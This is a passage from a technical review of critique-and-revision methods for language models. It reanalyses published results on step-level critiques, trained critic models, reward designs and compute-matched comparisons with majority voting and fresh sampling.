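| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 Nano | 26.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 Mini | – | 41.7 | 37.9 | 50.0 |

Step-level critiques outperformed outcome-level critiques by 8.5, 10.0 and 12.1 points. Chen attributes this to how finely the critique divides the solution, arguing that nothing else differed.

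But the two critics also read different things. A critic that sees only the final answer can't check the reasoning, so it has to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. It will probably miss more errors and raise more false alarms, which would lower accuracy even if the generator responded equally well to both kinds of critique. In a clean test, both critics would read the whole solution and one would leave the details out of its critique.

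The critiques also differed in their advice. In Chen's example, the generator counts one boundary case twice in step 5, its last step. The outcome-level critique recommends a different counting approach, which leads the generator to abandon a sound method and make a new error. The step-level critique marks steps 1 to 4 as correct, explains the double count in step 5 and gives the correction, which is to subtract 1. This example therefore compares misleading advice with an explanation that includes the correction.

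Choosing the best round after seeing the results made the leads look larger. After one round, step-level critiques were ahead by 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, but behind by 16.7 on AIME. After two rounds they led on all three benchmarks, by 3.3 to 9.4 points, and they stayed ahead after three and four. The choice of round affects the size of the advantage more than its direction. These are single runs, and the ten-point lead on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. The GPQA lead is about 17 questions out of 198, which is harder to attribute to chance.

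The comparison with the generator alone is much less reliable. The paper's most striking result is GPT-5.4 Nano's rise from 26.7% to 90.0% on AIME, but majority voting among five answers scored 88.9% without any critique. The 1.1-point difference amounts to a third of one problem, and Chen accepts that it's within the noise.

The 26.7% baseline is itself suspect. If each of the five answers is a fresh draw with a 26.7% chance of being right, at least one will be right at most 79% of the time. A vote can't be right unless one of the answers is, so for voting to reach 88.9%, the sampled answers must have been right far more often than the baseline implies. Most of the 63-point gain may therefore come from an unrepresentative baseline.

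Other baselines have similar problems. Chen describes all the results as single runs, but no whole number of right answers out of 30 gives the 11.7% or 90.2% listed for two other generators on AIME. On GPQA, voting scored 2.9 points below the listed accuracy of the generator alone, so that baseline may instead be too high. If it is, critiques helped more than the table suggests.

Chen also paired generators with critics from other models. Overall, five of the 11 pairs with a baseline scored below the generator alone even in their best round, although the paper's text counts six. The worst pair was Nemotron-3-Super with GLM-5.1 as its critic. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron's listed accuracy was 78.9% alone and 11.0% after one round. To cause that drop, the critiques would have had to break at least 86% of its working programs.

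Chen's explanation is that programming errors often show up only when the code runs, so a critic that can't run it misses them. That would make critiques useless but not this destructive. The baseline and the loop more likely ran under different conditions, such as different prompts or token limits. If so, the gains over the generator alone are as hard to interpret as the losses.

### Hints, borrowed solutions and extra attempts

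A model's critiques can improve results for three reasons besides explaining the error. The critic may hint at an answer it has seen, it may supply its own solution, or the loop may give the generator more attempts.

Jiang and colleagues' results are hard to interpret mainly because the critic's messages can contain hints. Their filter removes the final answer but not the steps next to it. In the divisibility problem, it would delete 33 but keep the advice to subtract 67 from 100. Maverick's 26.7-point gain on AIME therefore reflects the combined effect of locating the error, explaining it and giving hints. A better design would let the critic see the answer, so that it finds real errors, and then delete everything in its message that isn't about the error.

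Han and colleagues' ablation comes closest to this because it separates the reason from the remedy. Almost all the gain on MATH came with the reason, which suggests that hints aren't always what makes a critique work. But their critic wrote the reason after working out its own answer, and some reasons may have included that answer.

The second possibility is that the generator is borrowing a stronger critic's solution. Chen paired GPT-OSS-20B, listed at 11.7% on AIME 2025, with Gemma 4 31B, listed at 89.2%. With the critiques, the generator reached 70.0%. Suppose it copied the critic's answer with probability $s$ and otherwise performed as it did alone. Then

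$$0.892s + 0.117(1-s) = 0.700,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.75$. With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, the same calculation gives 0.77. Copying about three-quarters of the time would account for both gains, with no benefit from explanations. That doesn't prove that the generator copied anything, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Having the critic solve the problems itself would also have worked better. In all nine of Chen's pairs that combine two different models, the loop's best score was below the score listed for the critic alone. These baselines are doubtful, as explained above, but the gaps are mostly large, ranging from 8 to 62 points. A loop with a stronger critic makes practical sense only if the critic is too expensive to solve every problem or is better at checking than at solving.

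Chen reports that gains correlate at 0.90 with the gap between the critic's and the generator's standalone accuracy, and takes this as a sign that critiques work when the critic can detect errors that the generator can't. The same pattern would appear if the generator were borrowing the critic's solutions. The correlation is also weaker than reported. It's about 0.64 when calculated from all 11 pairs in the paper's summary, and it depends heavily on the two AIME pairs with GPT-OSS-20B. The largest gain, GPT-5.4 Nano's, came from a pair with no listed gap.

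Researchers could test for borrowing by showing the generator the critic's full solution in place of a critique. If the solution helps as much as the critique, the account of the error isn't needed. They could also use a critic that solves problems no better than the generator, but tools complicate this comparison. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o in both roles, yet only the critic could run Python, so it could pass on results that the generator couldn't compute.

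Jiang and colleagues' verdict condition controls well for extra attempts, since it had the same ten-round limit. Chen controls for them with majority voting. Step-level critiques beat voting by 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench but only matched it on AIME. However, Chen estimates that four rounds of critique used 1.2 to 1.4 times the budget of five votes.

In another comparison, Han and colleagues used the same critic only to accept or reject GPT-4o's solutions, drawing a new one after each rejection and showing the generator no feedback. Accuracy was 74.0% on MATH, 77.3% on ProverQA and 86.0% on StrategyQA, with an average of 1.3 to 1.6 solutions per problem. The best results with written feedback were 74.9%, 77.6% and 86.0%. On MATH, written feedback led to 18 more correct answers than a single new attempt, but only about three more than drawing solutions until the critic accepted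 one. Fresh draws also matched detailed feedback in most of the exact-checker experiments, with Blocksworld as the main exception.

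## Critics trained to produce useful explanations

The critics in the last three studies were general models that followed a prompt. Researchers can also train a critic, but then they need a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, and hiring people to check thousands of mathematical explanations is expensive. Instead, they usually judge a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. The generator revises its solution given the critique, and the critique counts as good if a program finds that the new answer matches the answer key.

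### Lucky revisions and unlucky ones

In the divisibility problem, a critique that wrongly blames step 1 may still make the generator recount everything and reach 33, in which case the signal rewards it. A critique that correctly explains the double counting in step 3 may be penalised because the generator then miscounts the multiples of 6.

How much this matters depends on how often each happens. Let $g$ be the share of critiques that are valid, $p$ the chance that a revision succeeds after a valid critique, and $q$ the chance that it succeeds after an invalid one. If one successful revision is enough to keep a critique, the valid share of the kept critiques is

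$$\frac{gp}{gp+(1-g)q}.$$

With invented rates of $g = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, it is 83%. The table compares this rule with two others in which the generator revises ten times from each critique.

| Rule for keeping a critique | Valid critiques kept | Invalid critiques kept | Valid share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only revision succeeds | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| At least 1 of 10 revisions succeeds | 99.9% | 65% | 61% |
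| At least 4 of 10 revisions succeed | 83% | 1.3% | 98% |

More revisions help only if the rule also requires more of them to succeed. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used the single-revision rule. Xi and colleagues (2024) used the strictest rule to build AutoMathCritique, a pipeline for producing training critiques.

Hand checks of the two datasets gave figures close to these. Zheng and colleagues counted a critique of a wrong solution as valid if it identified the first wrong step and explained why it was wrong. In their samples, 86% of the critiques from GSM8K and 85% of those from MATH were valid. In the same samples, 97% and 96% of the revisions were flawless, so at least 11% of the critiques in each were invalid but still led to a flawless revision. For AutoMathCritique, crowdworkers judged only 1.2% of the sampled data to be of low quality. The stricter filter probably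 explains only part of this low rate, because that pipeline also gave its critic more information about the errors.

The strict rule can discard most perfect explanations on hard problems. If the generator succeeds only 20% of the time even with a perfect explanation, just 12% of those explanations survive. The critic then trains on few examples of the errors it most needs to learn about.

A critique that states the answer will pass any of these filters, whatever it says about the error, and using more revisions doesn't fix this. For example, the AutoMathCritique sample described earlier gives the correct final count, so it would do well even if its explanation were nonsense.

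### Written critiques against bare labels

To build the Critic-CoT data, GPT-4 Turbo judged each solution step by step. If it named a wrong step, it also wrote a continuation from that step. The rules for keeping the results were simple:

| Original answer | Critique | Revised answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds no error | – | Discard and try again |
| Wrong | Names a wrong step | Wrong | Discard and try again |
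| Wrong | Names a wrong step | Right | Keep the critique and the revision |
| Right | Finds no error | – | Keep the critique |
| Right | Names a wrong step | – | Discard and try again |

The critic got up to 16 tries per solution, which raises the chance that a lucky revision gets a bad critique into the dataset. If the critic can't find the real error and each bad critique has a 10% chance of a lucky revision, 81% of such solutions will still end up with a critique in the dataset. The last rule also discards accurate critiques of solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. In the hand check, 8% of the kept critiques that approved a MATH solution had missed an error in it.

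Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on this data, then had the resulting model criticise its own solutions to produce more training data. The final model solves problems, criticises its solutions and revises them from the first step it rejects. For comparison, they trained versions that gave only a label for each step, or only one label for the whole solution. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of solutions for which the critic correctly judged whether the final answer was right.

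| Critic's output | GSM8K, detection | GSM8K, before and after revising | MATH500, detection | MATH500, before and after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall label | 88.0 | 87.7 → 89.7 | 63.0 | 51.8 → 53.6 |
| A label for each step | 89.5 | 88.0 → 89.2 | 63.8 | 50.4 → 52.6 |
| Written critique | 92.3 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 72.2 | 57.6 → 57.8 |

Writing out the reasons made the critic much better at detecting errors on MATH500, but revision then gained only 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for step labels.

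This is a poor comparison, though, because the two models started from different accuracies. Training on written critiques also raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 50.4% to 57.6%, while training on step labels left it at 50.4%. The critique-trained model therefore had fewer errors left to fix, and they were probably harder. It also finished 5.2 points ahead.

False alarms explain most of the rest. Judging from the published round-by-round percentages, the written-critique model flagged 158 wrong solutions and about 70 right ones. One round of revision fixed 28 wrong solutions and spoiled 49 right ones, so accuracy fell to 53.4%. By the seventh round, the totals were 29 fixed and 28 spoiled, a net gain of one problem in 500. With these rates, the gain formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 58%, almost exactly this generator's starting accuracy. The step-label critic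 caught only 89 of 248 wrong solutions but flagged just 22 right ones.

Better error detection can therefore make revision worse. A version trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques had the highest F1 score for detecting errors on MATH500. It caught 93.7% of the wrong solutions but also flagged about half of the right ones, and revision lowered its accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. (F1 here combines the share of wrong solutions that the critic flags with the share of its flags that are correct, so it gives no direct credit for leaving right solutions alone.)

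A better test would hold the generator and the set of flagged solutions fixed and vary only the words, as Han and colleagues did.

The same critic was more useful on MATH500 as a filter. Taking the most common of 512 answers gave 65.4%, and first discarding the solutions the critic rejected raised this to 68.4%. False alarms do less damage here because wrongly rejecting a solution removes one vote among hundreds, whereas revising it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. On AGIEval, a collection of standardised exam questions, revising helped more, gaining 3.9 points compared with 0.2 for filtering.

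### AutoMathCritique and a missing comparison

AutoMathCritique makes errors easier to criticise by controlling how they arise. Some flawed solutions are ordinary failed attempts. For others, the pipeline starts from a correct solution and either makes the generator's sampling more random from a chosen step or has the generator insert a specific kind of mistake. GPT-4o then writes the critique using a correct solution and, when available, the likely location and nature of the error. The resulting dataset contains 76,321 responses with step-level feedback, about half from GSM8K and half from MATH.

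Xi and colleagues trained critics from Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the generator, an 8B model, on 8,000 examples of revising from a critique. They also trained a control on the same revisions with the critiques removed, so that it learned to correct its solutions without feedback. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 54.8 | 17.2 |
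| None, generator trained to correct itself | 60.1 | 24.2 |
| Trained 8B critic | 63.3 | 24.3 |
| Trained 70B critic | 76.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.5 | 40.0 |

Accuracy on MATH rose 7.1 points with the 8B critic, but the control reached nearly the same accuracy without a critic. On GSM8K, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the critic than in the control. Most of the gain from a same-sized critic may therefore come from learning to revise. The critic's advantage over the control was larger when the researchers took the most common of five revised answers, at 75.4% against 67.2% on GSM8K and 30.7% against 26.1% on MATH, so its critiques did help somewhat. The 70B critic and GPT-4o helped far more, but they are much stronger than the generator and could have passed on parts of their own solutions.

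Xi and colleagues sorted problems into five difficulty levels by how many of 100 attempts the generator got right. The trained critic made little difference on the easiest problems and helped most on the harder ones. The gain formula predicts part of this pattern, since easy problems leave few errors to fix.

A critic can also be smaller than the generator. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5 models, a 3B critic improved generators with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the benefit became marginal as the generators grew, but on MATH it remained substantial even at 14B. The benefit was larger when solutions were selected for the critic using an answer key, so wrong verdicts made even this trained critic less useful.

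Xi and colleagues then used the critic to collect training data for the generator. In each of three rounds, the generator attempts every training problem several times. The system keeps the correct solutions, sends the wrong ones to the critic, and also keeps any revision that reaches the right answer. It then fine-tunes the original generator on everything it has kept. Without a critic, this kind of self-training collects many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones, and the imbalance grows with each round.

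With ten attempts per problem, the loop reached 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH, compared with 64.6% and 20.2% for self-training without a critic. Using the critic again at test time added only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The loop also made extra attempts at the problems the generator had failed, and a control that spent the same effort on fresh attempts at those problems would show how much the critiques mattered. In an ablation close to this control, varied critiques were not clearly better than several revisions from the same critique. Using one critique lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 73.8% but raised it on MATH from 31.3% to 31.6%.

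### A reward for finding the right step

By 2025, researchers had moved from filtering critiques to reinforcement learning, in which a critic writes many critiques and learns to favour the kinds that earn a reward. The reward does not have to depend on a revision. In *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic earns 1 if it identifies the first error or correctly reports that there is none, and 0 otherwise.

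This critic began as Qwen2.5-7B and first learned from 4,500 long critiques that a larger model had written in two passes. The first critiques often repeated the solution's reasoning and agreed with it, so in the second pass the larger model checked each step by a different method or looked for flaws in the first critique. The critic then went through reinforcement learning on human labels for individual steps. Its average F1 score for locating errors across six sets of solutions rose from 34.1 to 67.1, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

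Revision improved too, although the reward never mentioned it. The table gives results on MATH500, where fixed and spoiled are percentages of all problems.

| Generator and critic | Before | Fixed | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained 7B critic | 74.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepCritic | 74.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained 7B critic | 77.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 76.2 |
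| Qwen2.5-72B, DeepCritic | 77.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 82.0 |

A 7B critic thus raised the score of a 72B generator, ten times its size, by five points. The difference in size overstates the difference in ability, though, because the 72B generator started only three points ahead of the 7B one. On 60 AIME problems, the 7B generator solved three more with the critic and the 72B generator two more, which is too few to add much evidence.

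Yang and colleagues also found a clear case of a critic supplying answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, raised the two generators' scores even further, to 80.0% and 83.4%. But it often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and instead finished the solution, giving the correct answer. The researchers therefore reported its results separately.

DeepCritic's critiques also give the generator a mix of location, explanation and hint. In the paper's example, a solution requires two expressions to both be divisible by 4. The critique shows that this requirement is too strong, then derives the correct condition and a formula for the unknown. The experiment doesn't include a version where the generator receives only the step number. The reward checks only that number, so a critic could also earn it by identifying the right step for a false reason.

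### A reward for successful revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the critic's reward on the revision. In their method, CTRL, the critic critiques a program, the generator revises it, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new program passes every test. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards critics for successful revisions.

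A filter that keeps a critique after one lucky revision uses it as a full training example. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the critic each time a revision succeeds, so an invalid critique that works 10% of the time receives an average reward of 0.1, while a critique that works half the time receives 0.5. Over many trials, the critic should learn to prefer the second. The reward is noisy, however, because both the critique and the revision vary from one try to the next.

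Xie and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling a group of critiques for the same program and scoring each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for critique $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If all the revisions pass or all fail, no critique stands out and the critic learns nothing from that program.

The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic changed during training. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

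| Feedback | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Raw test results | 2.42 | 1.33 | 8.97 |
| Critique written after reading the test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| Critique by the untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Critique by a model fine-tuned on examples | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Critique by CTRL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| Three rounds with CTRL | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |

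The two rows with test results bear directly on whether explanations help, because in both the model is given information about how the program behaved when it ran. Turning those results into a critique raised accuracy by a further 2.79 points, about half from repairing more programs and half from no longer breaking programs that already worked. The critic was the same model as the generator, so its critiques could not pass on a stronger model's solution. However, writing the critique allowed extra reasoning, and the critiques included suggested fixes as well as reasons.

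After training, CTRL reached the same 11.76% without seeing any test results. Compared with the critic trained only on examples, it led the generator to fix 1.21 percentage points more programs and break 2.18 points fewer, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from preserving working programs. The generator broke 38% of its working programs with the example-trained critic and 11% with CTRL.

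The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it trained with. Xie and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 23.5% on CodeContests, compared with up to 106.1% for the original generator. The larger gain is relative to a low baseline, a rise from 7.88% to about 16%.

### Why better revisions don't teach a critic to judge

Reinforcement learning barely improved CTRL's verdicts. Its F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones had risen from 61.19 to 68.55 when the model learned from examples, and the revision reward took it only to 69.10. Several of the researchers behind AutoMathCritique later studied this weakness in mathematics. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on GSM8K with three rewards based on revisions:

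- One reward gives 1 whenever the revised answer is right.
- Another gives the change in correctness, so a repair earns 1 and a spoiled solution earns −1.
- A reward for correction gives 1 for repairing a wrong solution but only 0.2 for keeping a right one.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected correct solutions but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. The reward for correction produced more repairs but also spoiled too many correct solutions. In every case, the critic's verdicts got better on either correct or wrong solutions and worse on the other kind.

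Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because all three rewards depend on the revised answer and overlook the verdict. A short calculation makes the reason more specific. Suppose the critic thinks a solution is wrong with probability $w$. As in the gain formula, the generator fixes a flagged wrong solution with probability $c$ and keeps a falsely flagged right one with probability $k$. If unflagged solutions don't change, rewarding a right final answer makes flagging worthwhile only past the threshold in Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, restated here for the chance of being wrong:

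$$w > \frac{1-k}{c+1-k}.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $k = 0.5$, the threshold is 71%. A critic that assigns a 70% probability to a solution being wrong will get more reward by approving it. That may be the best policy for this generator, but it makes the verdict a poor indicator of whether the solution is correct. Rewarding the change in correctness gives the same threshold, because the original solution's score is fixed before the critic writes. The reward for correction lowers the threshold to 33%, so the critic will reject some solutions that are probably right.

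The calculation also shows why the critic learns so little from wrong solutions. It receives an average reward of only 0.2 for correctly flagging one, because the generator usually fails to fix it. If the verdict were rewarded directly, the critic would receive the full point.

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and revisions don't count. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revised answer and another 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table compares the resulting critic on MATH with one trained only on examples and one trained with the CTRL method. The "exact" columns give the accuracy when the answer key determines which solutions get revised.

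| Critic | 3B, revised | 3B, verdicts right | 3B, exact | 7B, revised | 7B, verdicts right | 7B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | – | 45.7 | – | – |
| Examples only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 67.6 | 55.7 |
| CTRL method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 50.2 | 53.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 | 85.2 | 63.1 |

Besides improving its verdicts, learning to judge solutions apparently taught Critique-RL's critic to write more useful critiques. With exact verdicts, every critic has the same task of explaining solutions that really are wrong, and Critique-RL still led the CTRL method by 3.1 points for the 3B models and 5.5 for the 7B models. These figures imply that the 7B generator repaired 32% of its wrong solutions with Critique-RL's critiques and 22% with the CTRL method's, so about two-thirds stayed wrong even with the better critiques.

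For the 3B models, the critic trained only on examples accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained on MATH. The verdict reward adds 1.7 and the final stage 2.7. It is unclear how much of the 7.3 depends on the critiques, because the generator had trained on 12,000 revisions and the comparison doesn't include revision without a critique. In AutoMathCritique, revision without a critique matched revision with the trained 8B critic on MATH.

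A result with a reasoning model strengthens the doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone correctly answered 21.6% of TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. With the example-trained critic it reached 29.8%, although only 24.4% of that critic's verdicts were right. A critic that approved every answer would be right 21.6% of the time, so this one may have been approving nearly everything. Critique-RL more than doubled the accuracy of the verdicts, to 51.1%, but the generator's accuracy rose only to 30.4%. Most of the generator's gain over 21.6% seems to come from having another attempt.

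The method also slightly helped a much larger generator. A 7B critic raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for the CTRL method. DeepCritic gained five points with the same generator and critics of the same size, but it used different prompts and started from a lower accuracy, so the two results don't show which training method is better.

### Adding human critiques

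Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts can reinforce poor explanations, because a critic that guesses correctly is rewarded whatever reasons it gave. This problem is worst when there are few possible verdicts. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that read two responses and say which is better, so a guess is right half the time. Guessing the first wrong step among ten is harder, but a critic judging a whole solution also has only two verdicts to choose from.

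EnGRICH adds human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another helper compares the critic's text with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in these groups, the critique scores

$$F = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that matches two points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. The critic receives a bonus proportional to this score only if it also prefers the right response, so a plausible critique can't make up for a wrong verdict. Because the helper learns to write its own lists, the bonus also applies to the 48,000 pairs that have no human critique.

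Across seven benchmarks of preference judgments, a 4B critic trained with the bonus averaged 69.2%, compared with 65.9% when the reward covered only the verdict. A 12B critic averaged 70.3% with the bonus and 67.4% without it. The bonus had a clearer effect on the explanations. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the critics' reasons with human ones in cases where the verdict was right. The share of the 12B critic's correct verdicts that came with unreliable reasons fell from 25.8% without the bonus to 17.1% with it.

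Li and colleagues also had two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, use the 4B critics' output to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those of the competing critics. EnGRICH was not rewarded for successful revisions, so it had no direct incentive to reveal the answer in its critiques. A similar list for a step-by-step solution could contain just the first wrong step and the reason it fails, which would reward an explanation without also rewarding a hint.

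## Revising one solution compared with sampling many

A critic that raises accuracy may still be a poor use of computing power. The generator could use the tokens (word fragments) that go to critiques and revisions to write more solutions from scratch, and a vote or a critic could then choose among them. In the planning puzzles, new samples matched most kinds of feedback. On AIME, a vote among five solutions matched Chen's step-level critiques. On MATH500, the Critic-CoT critic helped more by filtering votes than by guiding revisions.

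### Counting the cost

A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each solution or revision takes 500 tokens and each critique takes 300. Writing one solution and then critiquing and revising it four times would take 3,700 tokens, enough to write about seven independent solutions.

The number of input tokens depends on what stays in the prompt. In every round, the critic's prompt contains the problem and the latest solution, and the generator's prompt contains both plus the critique. If the generator's prompt also keeps all earlier solutions and critiques, as in Self-Refine, it grows by 800 tokens per round, for a total of 8,400 input tokens over four rounds of revision and 29,600 over eight. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the problem.

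| What the generator's prompt keeps | Tokens written | Tokens read | Samples for the same written tokens | Samples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest solution and critique | 3,700 | 6,100 | 7 | 16 |
| Every solution and critique | 3,700 | 10,900 | 7 | 24 |

Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, and caching avoids some of the rereading, so the number of samples that makes the comparison fair is often somewhere between these extremes. Researchers also use cruder measures. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* counts proof attempts, although a written reflection can add up to 1,024 tokens to an attempt.

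Sampling can take less time than revision even when it uses more tokens, because samples can run in parallel while each revision has to wait for the previous one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one longer chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than majority voting, but that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Their longer chains contained no critiques, but a revision loop has the same speed disadvantage.

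With an exact checker to pick out right solutions, the break-even point is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh draw solves this particular problem, and let one critique and revision cost as much as $n$ fresh draws. Revising is the better use of the budget if its success rate $c$ satisfies

$$c > 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With the sizes above and only the latest solution in the prompt, $n$ is 1.6 if only written tokens count and 3.8 if all tokens count equally. The table applies this to the earlier ten-step example with an error at step 8.

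| Kind of error | Fresh draw succeeds | Needed at $n=1.6$ | Needed at $n=3.8$ | Revision with location | Revision with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | 35% | 50% | 81% | 73% | 81% |
| Systematic | 8% | 12% | 27% | 16% | 73% |

After a systematic error, an explanation is easily worth the tokens it uses under either count. After a slip, it only breaks even if read tokens count in full. The thresholds are somewhat too strict for critiques that only locate the error, since naming a step takes fewer than 300 tokens and continuing from step 8 takes fewer tokens than writing a whole solution.

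So critiques should be most worthwhile on problems that the generator rarely solves. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel samples have solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute, and accuracy levels off under any practical budget.

### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

The first of these comparisons used summaries instead of step-by-step reasoning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise the summary and refine it. The models also refined summaries without a critique, a control that many later studies lack.

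For larger models, both direct refinement and refinement guided by critiques improved on the original summary. Critique-guided refinement did better than direct refinement only when the researchers sampled several critiques and used the one the model itself scored as most helpful. That took roughly as much compute as choosing the best of eight fresh summaries, and worked about as well. Choosing the best of eight direct refinements may have worked even better. Saunders and colleagues concluded that critiques might not be competitive at equal compute, though their results were noisy.

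Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter comparison on programming problems in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* When a program fails its tests, a feedback model uses the program and the error message to explain the failure, and the generator then writes a repair. They compared this method with writing the same total number of programs from scratch and checking them with the same tests.

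On APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did slightly better with repair than with fresh programs alone if it began with enough different drafts. Ten first drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, but two first drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. The general pattern held when the researchers counted generated tokens, including the explanations, but repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked through one draft at a time.

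The researchers then kept the generator but replaced its explanations with a stronger model's. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed every test. HumanEval is an easier set of programming problems.

| Generator and test | Own explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations | GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 9.1 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| Code Llama, APPS | 1.1 | 2.2 | – |
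| GPT-3.5, APPS | 4.7 | – | 11.5 |

With the stronger model's explanations, repair beat fresh sampling from the weaker generator at every budget. The budget counts programs, though, and ignores the higher price of the stronger model's tokens, which favors repair. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of having GPT-4 write the programs. As with Chen's mixed pairs, the stronger model may have passed on parts of its own solution.

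The most informative experiment compared human explanations of errors with GPT-4's own. Sixteen participants, mostly graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The success rate was 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

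The published counts for each program make this result more convincing. Human explanations led to more successful repairs than GPT-4's for 20 programs and fewer for five, with 15 ties. For seven programs, all 50 repairs based on GPT-4's explanations failed, but at least one based on a human explanation passed. For one of these seven, all 50 repairs based on human explanations passed. The earlier calculation predicts this pattern for systematic errors.

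Accuracy probably accounts for much of the difference. Olausson and colleagues read the explanations quickly and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Copied code can't explain the difference, since only two human explanations included code or pseudocode. The participants suggested a small change in 42 cases and a large one in 23, compared with 54 and 18 for GPT-4, so they didn't give more hints, although theirs were probably better.

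The failed program and the generator stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a correct explanation helps more than a doubtful one. It doesn't show how much a correct explanation adds to the test's error message, because no condition gave GPT-4 the message alone. It also wasn't a comparison at equal effort, since nobody counted the participants' time.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how the best balance between revising and sampling depends on the math problem, a question neither of the other two studies asked. They trained a model to revise by showing it up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, with no written critiques. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so they chose the final answer from the whole chain of answers, by a vote or with a trained scorer.

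With that safeguard, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. With a budget of 128 answers, revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while several chains with separate starting answers often worked best on hard ones. The researchers suggest that revision improves an answer that is already roughly right, while sampling can find a different approach. Choosing the balance by difficulty matched or beat independent sampling with as few as a quarter of the answers, such as 64 instead of 256.

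This budget counted only the number of answers, not the extra work of rereading up to four old ones each time. But the result fits the programming study, where repair also worked best after several different first drafts. Both results favour using part of the budget to write a few different first drafts before revising any of them.

### Equal budgets with newer models

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that small Qwen2.5 models generated, including their critiques. Self-Refine ran for three rounds and used five to six times as many tokens as one attempt. The baseline was a majority vote among as many samples as could be generated with the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on 150 questions per test.

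| Model and test | One attempt | Self-Refine | Majority vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
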